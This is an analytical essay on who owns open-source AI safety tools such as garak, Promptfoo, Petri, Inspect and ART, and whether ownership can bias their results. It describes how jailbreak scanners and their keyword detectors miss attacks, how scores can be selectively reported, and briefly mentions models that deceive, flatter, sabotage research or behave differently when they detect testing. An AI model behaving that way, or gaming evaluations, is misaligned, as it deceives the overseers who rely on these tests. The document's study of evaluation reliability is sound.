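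None of the five safety tools that passed to companies has moved to a closed licence so far. With only five tools, this is compatible with a true rate as high as 43% (Wilson interval), and some of the handoffs are recent. Counting licence changes also misses other kinds of loss. Agent Scan kept its Apache 2.0 licence when Snyk began requiring an account, and LLM Guard was still under the MIT licence when Protect AI stopped maintaining it.

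## Whether ownership affects what a safety tool reports

A company can keep a safety tool open and well maintained and still prefer some results over others. NVIDIA controls garak, which can test NVIDIA's own Nemotron language models and NeMo Guardrails filter. OpenAI earns most of its money from its models, and it controls Promptfoo, which people use to compare those models with Anthropic's and Google's. Both companies have a conflict of interest because the test results can help or hurt their own products. The conflict exists even if they never act on it, so it is a reason to check the tools but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

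### What the owners could gain, and how

A business choosing a model may run Promptfoo on several and buy the one that does best, so even a small bias toward OpenAI's models could be worth a lot of money to OpenAI. NVIDIA's interests are more mixed. It would like Nemotron to do well, but high failure rates on unprotected models help make the case for guardrails. It also has little reason to embarrass OpenAI or Anthropic, since it has backed both companies, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Snyk sells security software and could be tempted to raise too many alarms, because a worrying scan helps sell its paid platform.

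An owner wouldn't have to falsify anything. It could favour its own products through ordinary decisions about the tool.

| Decision | How an owner could benefit |
|---|---|
| Which attacks to add | Put off adding an attack that works well on its own model |
| Which detector to use by default | Choose one that tends to miss its own model's failures |
| Which vendors' connectors to repair | Fix its own at once and leave a competitor's broken |
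| When to disclose a flaw | Repair its own model before publishing the attack |
| Which results to publish | Report the scans that went well |

It can be hard to tell whether a tool's default settings favor its owner. One of garak's detectors uses a language model to judge replies. In garak's reference documentation, the default judge is Meta's Llama 3 70B, accessed through NVIDIA's NIM service. The default therefore directs users to NVIDIA's service, but not to an NVIDIA model.

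Whoever chooses the models that a tool uses for comparison also has some say in which models look safe. garak's *Calibration* explains how garak can rate a model relative to others. The developers run the tests on a "bag" of recent models, then compare the target model's pass rate with the average and spread of the bag's pass rates. A target that passes 80% of a test is one standard deviation above average if the bag averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, but one below if the bag averages 90% with the same spread.

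### How much the choice of test matters

Results from safety tools vary a great deal even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran 2024 versions of garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models. They used about 5,000 prompts and relied on each scanner's detectors to determine which attacks had succeeded. The table gives the success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

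| Scanner | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Mistral Small | Command R (Cohere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 39% | 55% | 59% | 73% |
| CyberSecEval | 45% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| PyRIT | 7% | 9% | 30% | 8% |
| Giskard | 10% | 8% | 18% | 57% |

GPT-4o's rate ranged from 8% to 55% depending on the scanner, and the ranking of the models also changed. Command R came last under three of the scanners and second under PyRIT. Each scanner sent its own prompts, so much of this variation probably comes from the choice of attacks.

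The detectors also made many mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 replies by hand as successful or failed attacks. They left out ambiguous replies, so the detectors may do worse in ordinary use. garak had the largest margin of error, 26%, on attacks meant to draw prejudiced or misleading text from Command R. It had reported a success rate of only 23% for those attacks. Brokman and colleagues equate this margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If a detector missed 37% of successful attacks and raised no false alarms, a true attack success rate of 40% would appear as about 25%.

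Some of the errors had trivial causes. One garak detector looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a reply that began "ANTI-DAN here!" because the colon was missing. A Giskard detector counted a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the reply offered to produce unethical content. PyRIT, which uses a language model as its judge, was the most reliable of the four overall, but it had a margin of error of almost 23% on longer conversations with Llama 3.

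Errors like these can favour one vendor without anyone intending it. On the same group of attacks, garak's margin of error was 26% for Command R and 13% for GPT-4o. Keyword detectors depend on the phrases a model uses, and vendors train their models to refuse in different words.

The figures also allow a rough check for favouritism. Meta's Llama 3 resisted jailbreaks best under Meta's own tool, CyberSecEval, but it also came first under garak and PyRIT, so the CyberSecEval result doesn't look like favouritism. The figures don't allow the same check for garak, which NVIDIA owns, because Brokman and colleagues didn't test an NVIDIA model.

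### The same replies under two detectors

AVID (2026), the public database where garak's users can send their findings, has a record that isolates the effect of the detector. A garak probe sent OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b variations of a well-known jailbreak that tells a model to play "DAN", a character who can "do anything now". garak then ran two detectors on the 127 replies. AVID also has results for the same probe on Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct.

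| Detector | What counts as a failure | gpt-oss-20b | rnj-1-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | The reply contains "[DAN]", "DAN:" or "DAN Mode enabled" | 0 of 127 (0%) | 127 of 127 (100%) |
| MitigationBypass | The reply contains no known refusal phrase | 60 of 127 (47.2%) | 82 of 127 (64.6%) |

According to garak's documentation, the DAN detector only checks whether the model has adopted the character's label. A model that gave harmful instructions without the label would pass. MitigationBypass checks for a list of refusal phrases that garak's developers took from old ChatGPT conversations, so a model that refuses in other words would fail.

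Sixty of gpt-oss-20b's replies contained neither a DAN label nor a known refusal phrase. The model may have complied in some and refused in unfamiliar words in others, but someone would have to read them to find out. Forty-five of rnj-1-instruct's replies contained both a label and a refusal phrase. The two models differ by 100 points under one detector and about 17 under the other.

garak lists DAN as this probe's primary detector and MitigationBypass as an additional one. A company that quoted only the primary detector could truthfully report that OpenAI's model had a failure rate of zero, and a competitor could just as truthfully report 47%.

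garak's developers warn against using the scores this way. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and adds that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark, since users configure each run differently and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. A developer who scans the same chatbot before and after a change, with the same detector, is on firmer ground than someone who ranks vendors.

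The developers have also begun to measure the detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests on replies that people and language models have already labelled. If TP is the number of real failures that a detector catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of failures it misses, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

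The example results, dated January 2026, cover 38 detectors. A detector with low recall would make a model look safer than it is, because it would miss many of the model's failures. But garak calculates one set of scores per detector, without separating them by vendor, so a detector that missed failures mostly in one vendor's models could still get a good F1 score. According to the documentation, F1 also may not mean much for simple text matchers such as the DAN detector.

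### Looking for bias in garak and Promptfoo

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of NVIDIA or OpenAI biasing either tool towards its own products. Nobody seems to have tested for it, though, so this is only weak reassurance.

Dropped support for a competitor would be the easiest sign of an owner's influence to find. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues listed built-in connectors for Hugging Face, Cohere, OpenAI and Replicate, and garak's README that December also listed Groq, whose chips competed with NVIDIA's. All five were still in the guide for version 0.15.0. It isn't clear whether garak still supports Octo ML, another platform on the 2024 list. As with Promptfoo, a listing doesn't prove that a connector works. To check that, someone would have to run each connector after every release and record how long any failures last.

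Selective publication is harder to detect. NVIDIA says it stores the data from its risk evaluations in its model cards, the descriptions that accompany its models. One card, *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b*, reports scores on tasks such as translation and handling very long texts, and links to the settings so that others can repeat the tests. It's unclear how consistently NVIDIA publishes garak results for its own models. To show that it was hiding bad results, someone would need to know which scans it had run.

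Complaints from competitors would be useful evidence of bias, but a lack of complaints would be only weak evidence against it. A vendor that thought garak had misjudged its model could propose a correction to the code, and might prefer that to arguing publicly about how often its model fails.

Researchers could properly test for bias with fairly modest resources. They could attack NVIDIA's models and several competitors' with the same prompts, have people label the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate each detector's recall for each vendor. If a detector caught 70% of the successful attacks on one vendor's models and 60% on another's, about 350 successful attacks per vendor would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Old versions of garak are still available, so the researchers could also run its 2023 detectors on the same replies to see whether any gap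 had grown under NVIDIA.

### What happened in drug trials and a model ranking

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers examined more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

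Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate-quality for the first figure and low-quality for the second. They had only four papers on reports of harm and couldn't tell whether funding affected those reports.

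Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on most measures and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Lundh and colleagues attribute the gap to an industry bias that the standard checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways they suggest this bias could arise, including question framing, study design and selective reporting. Companies may also pay for trials of products they already expect to work, which would explain part of the gap without any distortion.

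More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is, because favourable results were common in both groups.

The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a company that scans its own model with its own tool and publishes the result. When an outsider uses garak to test an NVIDIA model, NVIDIA has influenced the attacks and the detectors but can't choose which results the outsider publishes. The drug figures are therefore a reason to expect some bias when owners report on their own models, but we can't estimate its size from them.

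A tool that began at a university isn't necessarily neutral. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, grew out of a university research project. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a company they like, but it doesn't prevent a company from choosing which of its models' scores to publish.

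*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleges that the Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period studied. Scores contain some luck, so the best of several is usually too high. If ten equally good versions had scores with normally distributed errors, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value.

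In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes against the other model. The size of the gain depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the researchers also entered private versions in the real Arena and found that even identical or nearly identical models could gain an advantage.

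None of these companies needed to own the Arena to benefit. Any vendor could do the same with garak by scanning ten versions of its model and publishing the best result. A university that owned garak couldn't prevent this, although it wouldn't have a competing model to protect.

### What open code can reveal

A scanner with open code is easier to check than a drug trial. Few people could repeat a trial with thousands of patients, but anyone with access to the same model can rerun a garak scan. Each run also produces a file with every prompt, reply and score, so an auditor can apply a different detector to the same replies without running the attack again. Some other companies use garak's code, which gives them a reason to examine it. IBM's *Evaluators Reference*, for instance, lists garak's encoding detectors among the evaluators available in ARES, IBM's testing tool.

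Owners also gain from finding flaws in their own products before attackers do. NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker*, a guide to its auditing service, uses an NVIDIA Nemotron model as the example target. If NVIDIA weakened garak's tests to make Nemotron look safer, its engineers and customers would lose warnings about the model's flaws. OpenAI is in a similar position with Promptfoo and its Frontier platform. Either company would also risk a scandal if someone found a rigged test in public code.

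This is a good argument against crude bias, such as a detector that goes easy on one vendor's models, but it works less well against omission. A company could use a new attack internally for months before adding it to the public tool, and meanwhile train its own model to resist it. The repository's history would show when the attack became public but not when the company discovered it. Keeping one probe private also takes much less work than maintaining a second, secret version of the scanner.

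Some safety tools also do part of their work on a company's server, as Agent Scan does on Snyk's. Outsiders can't read the code there, and Snyk's limit on large-scale scanning makes it harder to test Agent Scan with known attacks.

Publishing methods is useful, but it doesn't prevent results from favouring the sponsor. NVIDIA's *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* says that the company has published full evaluation settings with every model release since Nemotron 3 Nano, which should make its reported scores easier to reproduce. But in the recent drug trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those that published a full protocol and 84% of those that didn't. The second group had only 50 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that disclosure made results less favourable.

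Open code also helps only if someone checks it. garak had been public for more than a year when Brokman and colleagues published their work, and they knew of no earlier hands-on comparison of such scanners.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA may soon own a much larger part of the system that garak belongs to. On 3 September 2026, it confirmed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, for about $12.9 billion. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that the site had 18 million developers and more than three million models. The purchase had not closed by October 2026, and NVIDIA expects it to close in the first half of 2027.

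garak can test models from Hugging Face, and at least one of its toxicity detectors was built on a classifier hosted there. After the purchase, NVIDIA would control a leading scanner and the site that distributes many of the models people scan with it, while also making models of its own. It could, for example, decide whether to display garak results beside each model, and which detectors to use for them. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to do this. But a default on a site of that size would reach far more people than a default in garak, many of whom would never run a scan themselves.

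Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and will not require NVIDIA's chips. The Indian Express noted that commenters were concerned NVIDIA could keep the site open to everyone but still make models run best on its own hardware. Safety tests could have a similar problem if NVIDIA supported every vendor but dealt with problems in its own models more quickly.

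Competitors may also leave without being pushed out. After SpaceX bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it couldn't be sure the new owner would respect its contract. If chip makers or model vendors reacted the same way to NVIDIA's purchase, Hugging Face's coverage would become less neutral even if NVIDIA kept every promise. This is less of a risk for garak because its users connect to most commercial models with their own accounts.

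The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV. It has also looked at NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That sale worried specialists who depend on the software, and NVIDIA promised continued support and open access. The department's questions don't imply wrongdoing and may not lead to any action. They concern competition in the AI market, so even a full investigation might not examine how NVIDIA's safety tools treat its competitors.

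## Safety tools kept by foundations, nonprofits, governments and volunteers

How good a company looks as an owner depends on who else would have taken the tool. Some safety tools are kept by organizations that don't sell models. Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit, IBM gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a foundation, and the UK government built Inspect. A university group rebuilt Safety Gym after OpenAI stopped maintaining it. In each case someone, often a company, still has to pay the developers.

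### Petri and Inspect

Petri tests for bad behaviour that shows up over a long conversation, such as deception or flattery. One language model, the auditor, talks to the model under test over many turns and simulates its users and tools. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, researchers can use it to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of work.

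Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to test every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that people across the industry would trust its results. Promptfoo, by contrast, was bought by an AI developer, OpenAI.

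Anthropic was still adding features to the tool when it handed it over. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each one. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running the target with its real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that normally surrounds it. Realism matters because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

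A tool with a neutral owner can still produce biased results. Whoever runs Petri chooses the auditor and judge models, and a judge may score models from its own vendor more leniently. Dish also works best with the target's real instructions and software, which a vendor always has for its own products but an outsider may lack.

Anthropic didn't announce who would pay for Meridian's work on Petri, or whether its own staff would continue to contribute. If most of the money comes from AI companies, they could still weaken the tool by withdrawing their funding. If they did, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, would both have good reason to help. Anthropic relies on Petri for its own model releases, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

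AISI had already built its own tool, Inspect, which it released in May 2024 under the MIT licence. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Other developers can build on these parts, and Petri runs on Inspect.

Inspect may no longer be purely a government tool. Anthropic lists it among the tools at Meridian Labs, alongside one called Scout. It's unclear whether AISI has transferred any control to Meridian or only shares the work.

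British taxpayers have paid for at least part of Inspect. AISI has no model to sell, but it needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its priorities can also change, as they did in February 2025, when the government narrowed its focus and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Inspect survived that change, probably because AISI needs it for its own tests. If AISI stopped paying, Meridian might be able to continue the work, unless AISI also funds Meridian's share.

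### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. It tests whether small, deliberate changes to a model's input can make the model fail. For an image classifier, one of the simplest attacks calculates

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

where *x* is the original image, *L* is the classifier's error on it, and *ε* limits how much each pixel can change. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would increase the error, and the attack moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction. A person may see no difference in the altered image, but the classifier may mistake a panda for a gibbon.

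ART also includes attacks that corrupt a model's training data or extract private information from it, and defences against both. It works with several machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, so its maintainers have to keep up with changes in all of them.

In 2020, IBM gave ART to what is now LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation. Owotogbe and colleagues found that ART was still active in January 2026, when it was nearly eight years old.

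The foundation may deserve little of the credit. IBM researchers kept doing much of the work after the donation, and the project also acknowledges funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. If IBM withdrew its researchers, the foundation could keep the repository open and let other people merge changes, but it would have to find those people. PyTorch had chip makers to take on more of the work, but it isn't clear that any other company depends on ART enough to replace IBM.

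The foundation protects ART's users from an abrupt change of direction. If ART stops suiting IBM's business, IBM can't take back the project's name and official repository, as it could have before 2020. The donation did less to make ART neutral, because IBM still makes its own models and its researchers still wrote much of ART's code.

### Safety Gym and its academic successor

Safety Gym shows that a company can also leave a tool for academics to pick up. OpenAI released it in 2019 to test whether an AI system can learn a task without doing damage along the way. A simulated robot might have to reach a target in a room with fragile vases and hazardous areas. It earns a reward for getting closer to the target and a separate cost for each unsafe event. The aim is to find a policy, or way of acting, π, that solves

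maximize E[Σ *rₜ*] subject to E[Σ *cₜ*] ≤ *d*

where *rₜ* and *cₜ* are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over many attempts when the robot follows π, and *d* is the most cost that the researcher will accept. A robot that reaches the target quickly by driving through the hazards gets a high reward but breaks the limit. Adding the cost to the reward as a fixed penalty would hide this, because a large enough reward could make up for any amount of damage.

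OpenAI soon marked the Safety Gym repository as an archive and told users to expect no updates. Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, which lets Python programs use the physics simulator MuJoCo, and OpenAI stopped maintaining that as well. As new versions of Python and MuJoCo came out, researchers found Safety Gym increasingly difficult to install.

A group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. They rebuilt the tasks using MuJoCo's own Python interface and Gymnasium, the nonprofit Farama Foundation's continuation of another OpenAI tool. They also added new tasks, including some with several robots and some in which the robot must rely on camera images.

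OpenAI kept control of Safety Gym and the academics built a replacement, so this was not strictly a handoff or a rescue, but it gave users what they needed. It also suited the academics, who published the replacement as a new benchmark at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Volunteers can revive an old tool without the reward of a publication, as they did with SHAP, a library for explaining models' predictions, but they must do the work in unpaid time.

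Safety-Gymnasium now depends on university posts and research grants, like most academic tools. If its developers stop maintaining it, users will still have an open licence and a recent copy of the code, but no organization has promised to continue the work. Another group might build a third version, but researchers would then have to rerun old experiments to compare results fairly.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

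NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting AI systems and agents. On 2 September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which promised it neutral governance. The Stack reported that the alliance's members included Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is no sign that garak moved to the Linux Foundation with the Open Secure AI Alliance. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* lists the members' contributions without mentioning garak. The contributions include MDASH, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for software bugs and debate them, and Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for storing models. NVIDIA contributed models, data and research on the software that runs agents. That research produced NOOA, which is meant to make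 agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

Contributors to the alliance don't necessarily give up control of their tools. Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributed work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give programs a verifiable identity. Those projects belonged to another Linux Foundation body before the alliance existed. Nothing suggests that Microsoft or NVIDIA transferred a repository in September. The alliance itself changed hands, meaning its meetings, joint projects and proposed standards.

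One of those projects could help tools like garak. The alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI systems. Members would turn repeated failures into reusable tests. Real incidents would be a better source of new attacks than public jailbreak prompts. But the exchange was only a proposal when the alliance moved, and someone would have to turn each finding into a working probe.

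OpenAI and Anthropic have not joined the alliance, which limits its neutrality regardless of its rules. NVIDIA's role in founding it may have deterred them. They may also have had little interest in a group that promotes open models, since they mainly sell access to closed ones. But both companies joined NVIDIA in Akrites, a security project that the Linux Foundation itself started, so they are willing to work with NVIDIA on some terms.

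### Akrites, a maintainer of last resort

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June, with about 20 founding members, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. AI models can now find flaws in a large open-source project within minutes. Many organizations scan the same code and report the same flaws, so maintainers receive more reports than they can read. The Akrites team plans to gather the reports, remove duplicates, check the findings and help fix the flaws. Perron (2026), who directs Akrites's response team, wrote that the team would normally have a patch ready before disclosing a flaw and would try to involve the project's maintainers early.

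Each Akrites member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, provides the initial money. By August, Akrites' chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, had received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September.

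Akrites has also committed to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer, and to publish fixes for the latest version. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites' founding members, repeats the promise. Neither document defines "critical" or "active".

The promise caused an argument on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Schwartz (2026) had heard that Akrites would step in whenever a project was too slow to fix something. He thought the Linux Foundation should have been paying exhausted maintainers instead of preparing to work around them. Wheeler (2026), who works for the foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the promise applied only to projects with no active maintainer. Another participant, Sebastian Pipping, asked how many weeks without a fix or other activity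 would make a maintainer inactive.

Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, suggested that a post from Alpha-Omega might explain the method. An essay with almost the same title, *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), describes a test that would answer much of Pipping's question. The test sorts 5,874 repositories behind widely used packages by what happened in the previous year.

| State | Activity in the past year | Share |
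|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular commits by people, or a release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with write access responded or made a change | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had archived the repository, or people filed requests and nobody with write access acted | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No activity, and no requests to respond to | 18.9% |

This test is fairer than counting the months since the last commit, because a small, finished program isn't dead until a request for help goes unanswered. LLM Guard would count as dead because its owner archived it. Vigil would be dead or unknown, depending on whether anyone had recently asked for a change. But the test doesn't establish who has the right to apply it. Schwartz quoted a new policy from pkgconf, a tool used in building software, that lets only the project's own maintainers declare it unmaintained.

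Shepherd (2026) objected on legal grounds that a project's licence and copyright stay the same when its maintainer disappears, so Akrites can't gain new rights by declaring itself the maintainer. A licence may let Akrites publish a changed copy without letting it use the project's name. The pkgconf policy similarly allows forks under a different name but threatens to ban any organization that presents itself as the project's maintainer of last resort.

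Rainbolt (2026) called this hair-splitting. His example was cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI tools had found many flaws. If its licence required a new name, Akrites could simply rename its copy, as the Linux Foundation did when it created Valkey from Redis. Users would at least have a safe version to move to.

Shepherd is right that Akrites can't override a licence, and Rainbolt is right that most open-source licences leave room for a fork. But Akrites promised to reach everyone, and a fork under a new name won't do that. People who install the old package will keep getting the old code, as users of LLM Guard do. Linux distributions can add a fix to the packages they supply, but the registries for languages such as Python and JavaScript have no equivalent role. *Weekend at Bernie's* found 1,414 dead or dormant packages with only one account that could publish a new version. Unless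 the account's owner helps, Akrites would need the registry's agreement to publish a fix under the package's old name.

Even then, Akrites would only partly solve the problem of abandoned safety tools. It offers to fix security flaws in important packages, and few AI scanners are likely to be important enough. It has not offered to write the new probes or retrain the detectors that an ageing scanner needs. Robinson also told TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that Akrites would try to find long-term stewards for the abandoned projects it came across, which may help these tools more.

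Chainguard, a security company that belongs to Akrites, already takes on abandoned projects itself. IT Brew's *An ‘EmeritOSS’ effort maintains archived open-source projects* (2026) describes a programme Chainguard announced in December 2025 for mature software whose maintainers have left. The programme had 13 projects by the end of January, including Kaniko, a Google tool for packaging programs. This is the clearest case so far of a company rescuing abandoned software, though none of the projects named is an AI safety tool. The programme depends on one company's budget, and Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, publicly questioned whether the return would justify the cost.

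### Whether foundations supply labour

The table compares these hosts with NVIDIA. All the tools in it are free under open-source licences, so the main difference in openness is who can merge changes.

| Tool and host | Who pays for the work | Maintenance | Neutrality | If the payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, at NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Frequent releases | The owner sells competing products | A fork would need new paid developers |
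| ART, at the Linux Foundation | IBM, with past support from DARPA | Active in January 2026 | No single company owns it, but IBM supplies much of the code | The foundation keeps the project but has to find developers |
| Petri, at Meridian Labs | Unclear | New version at the handoff | The owner sells no models | Anthropic and AISI have reasons to help |
| Inspect, at AISI and possibly Meridian Labs | The UK government, at least in part | AISI relies on it for its own tests | No models to sell, but AISI needs vendors' cooperation | Meridian might continue |
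| Safety-Gymnasium, at Peking University | The university and research grants | Rebuilt in 2023, recent activity unclear | No commercial product to favour | Another group would have to take over |

People sometimes say that a foundation supplies neutrality but not labour. ART is one example, because the Linux Foundation hosted it while IBM's researchers kept working on it. PyTorch's move to a foundation also brought almost no overall increase in work. libxml2 is an even clearer example, because GNOME hosted it while its maintainer worked mostly unpaid.

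Akrites is a partial exception. The Linux Foundation employs some of Akrites's staff and requires members to lend engineers. This usefully makes companies share the work, but Akrites still depends on them for labour. Most of the engineers will remain on company payrolls, and a member that leaves will presumably take its engineers with it.

The claim about neutrality is also overstated. A foundation can stop one company from closing the official version or taking back its name, but it can't ensure that the people who write the tests treat every vendor equally, especially if they all work for one vendor. It can't make competitors take part either, as the Open Secure AI Alliance has found.

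Meridian Labs and AISI can hire their own developers, so they can both develop a tool and keep it independent for as long as someone funds them. OpenVAS, by contrast, gets its developers from a company that sells subscriptions.

If NVIDIA gave garak to the Linux Foundation, rival vendors might be more willing to trust it and contribute to it. NVIDIA could no longer close the official version on its own, and outsiders might get a formal say in who becomes a maintainer. But garak would still need paid developers, and at first they would almost certainly be the same NVIDIA employees.
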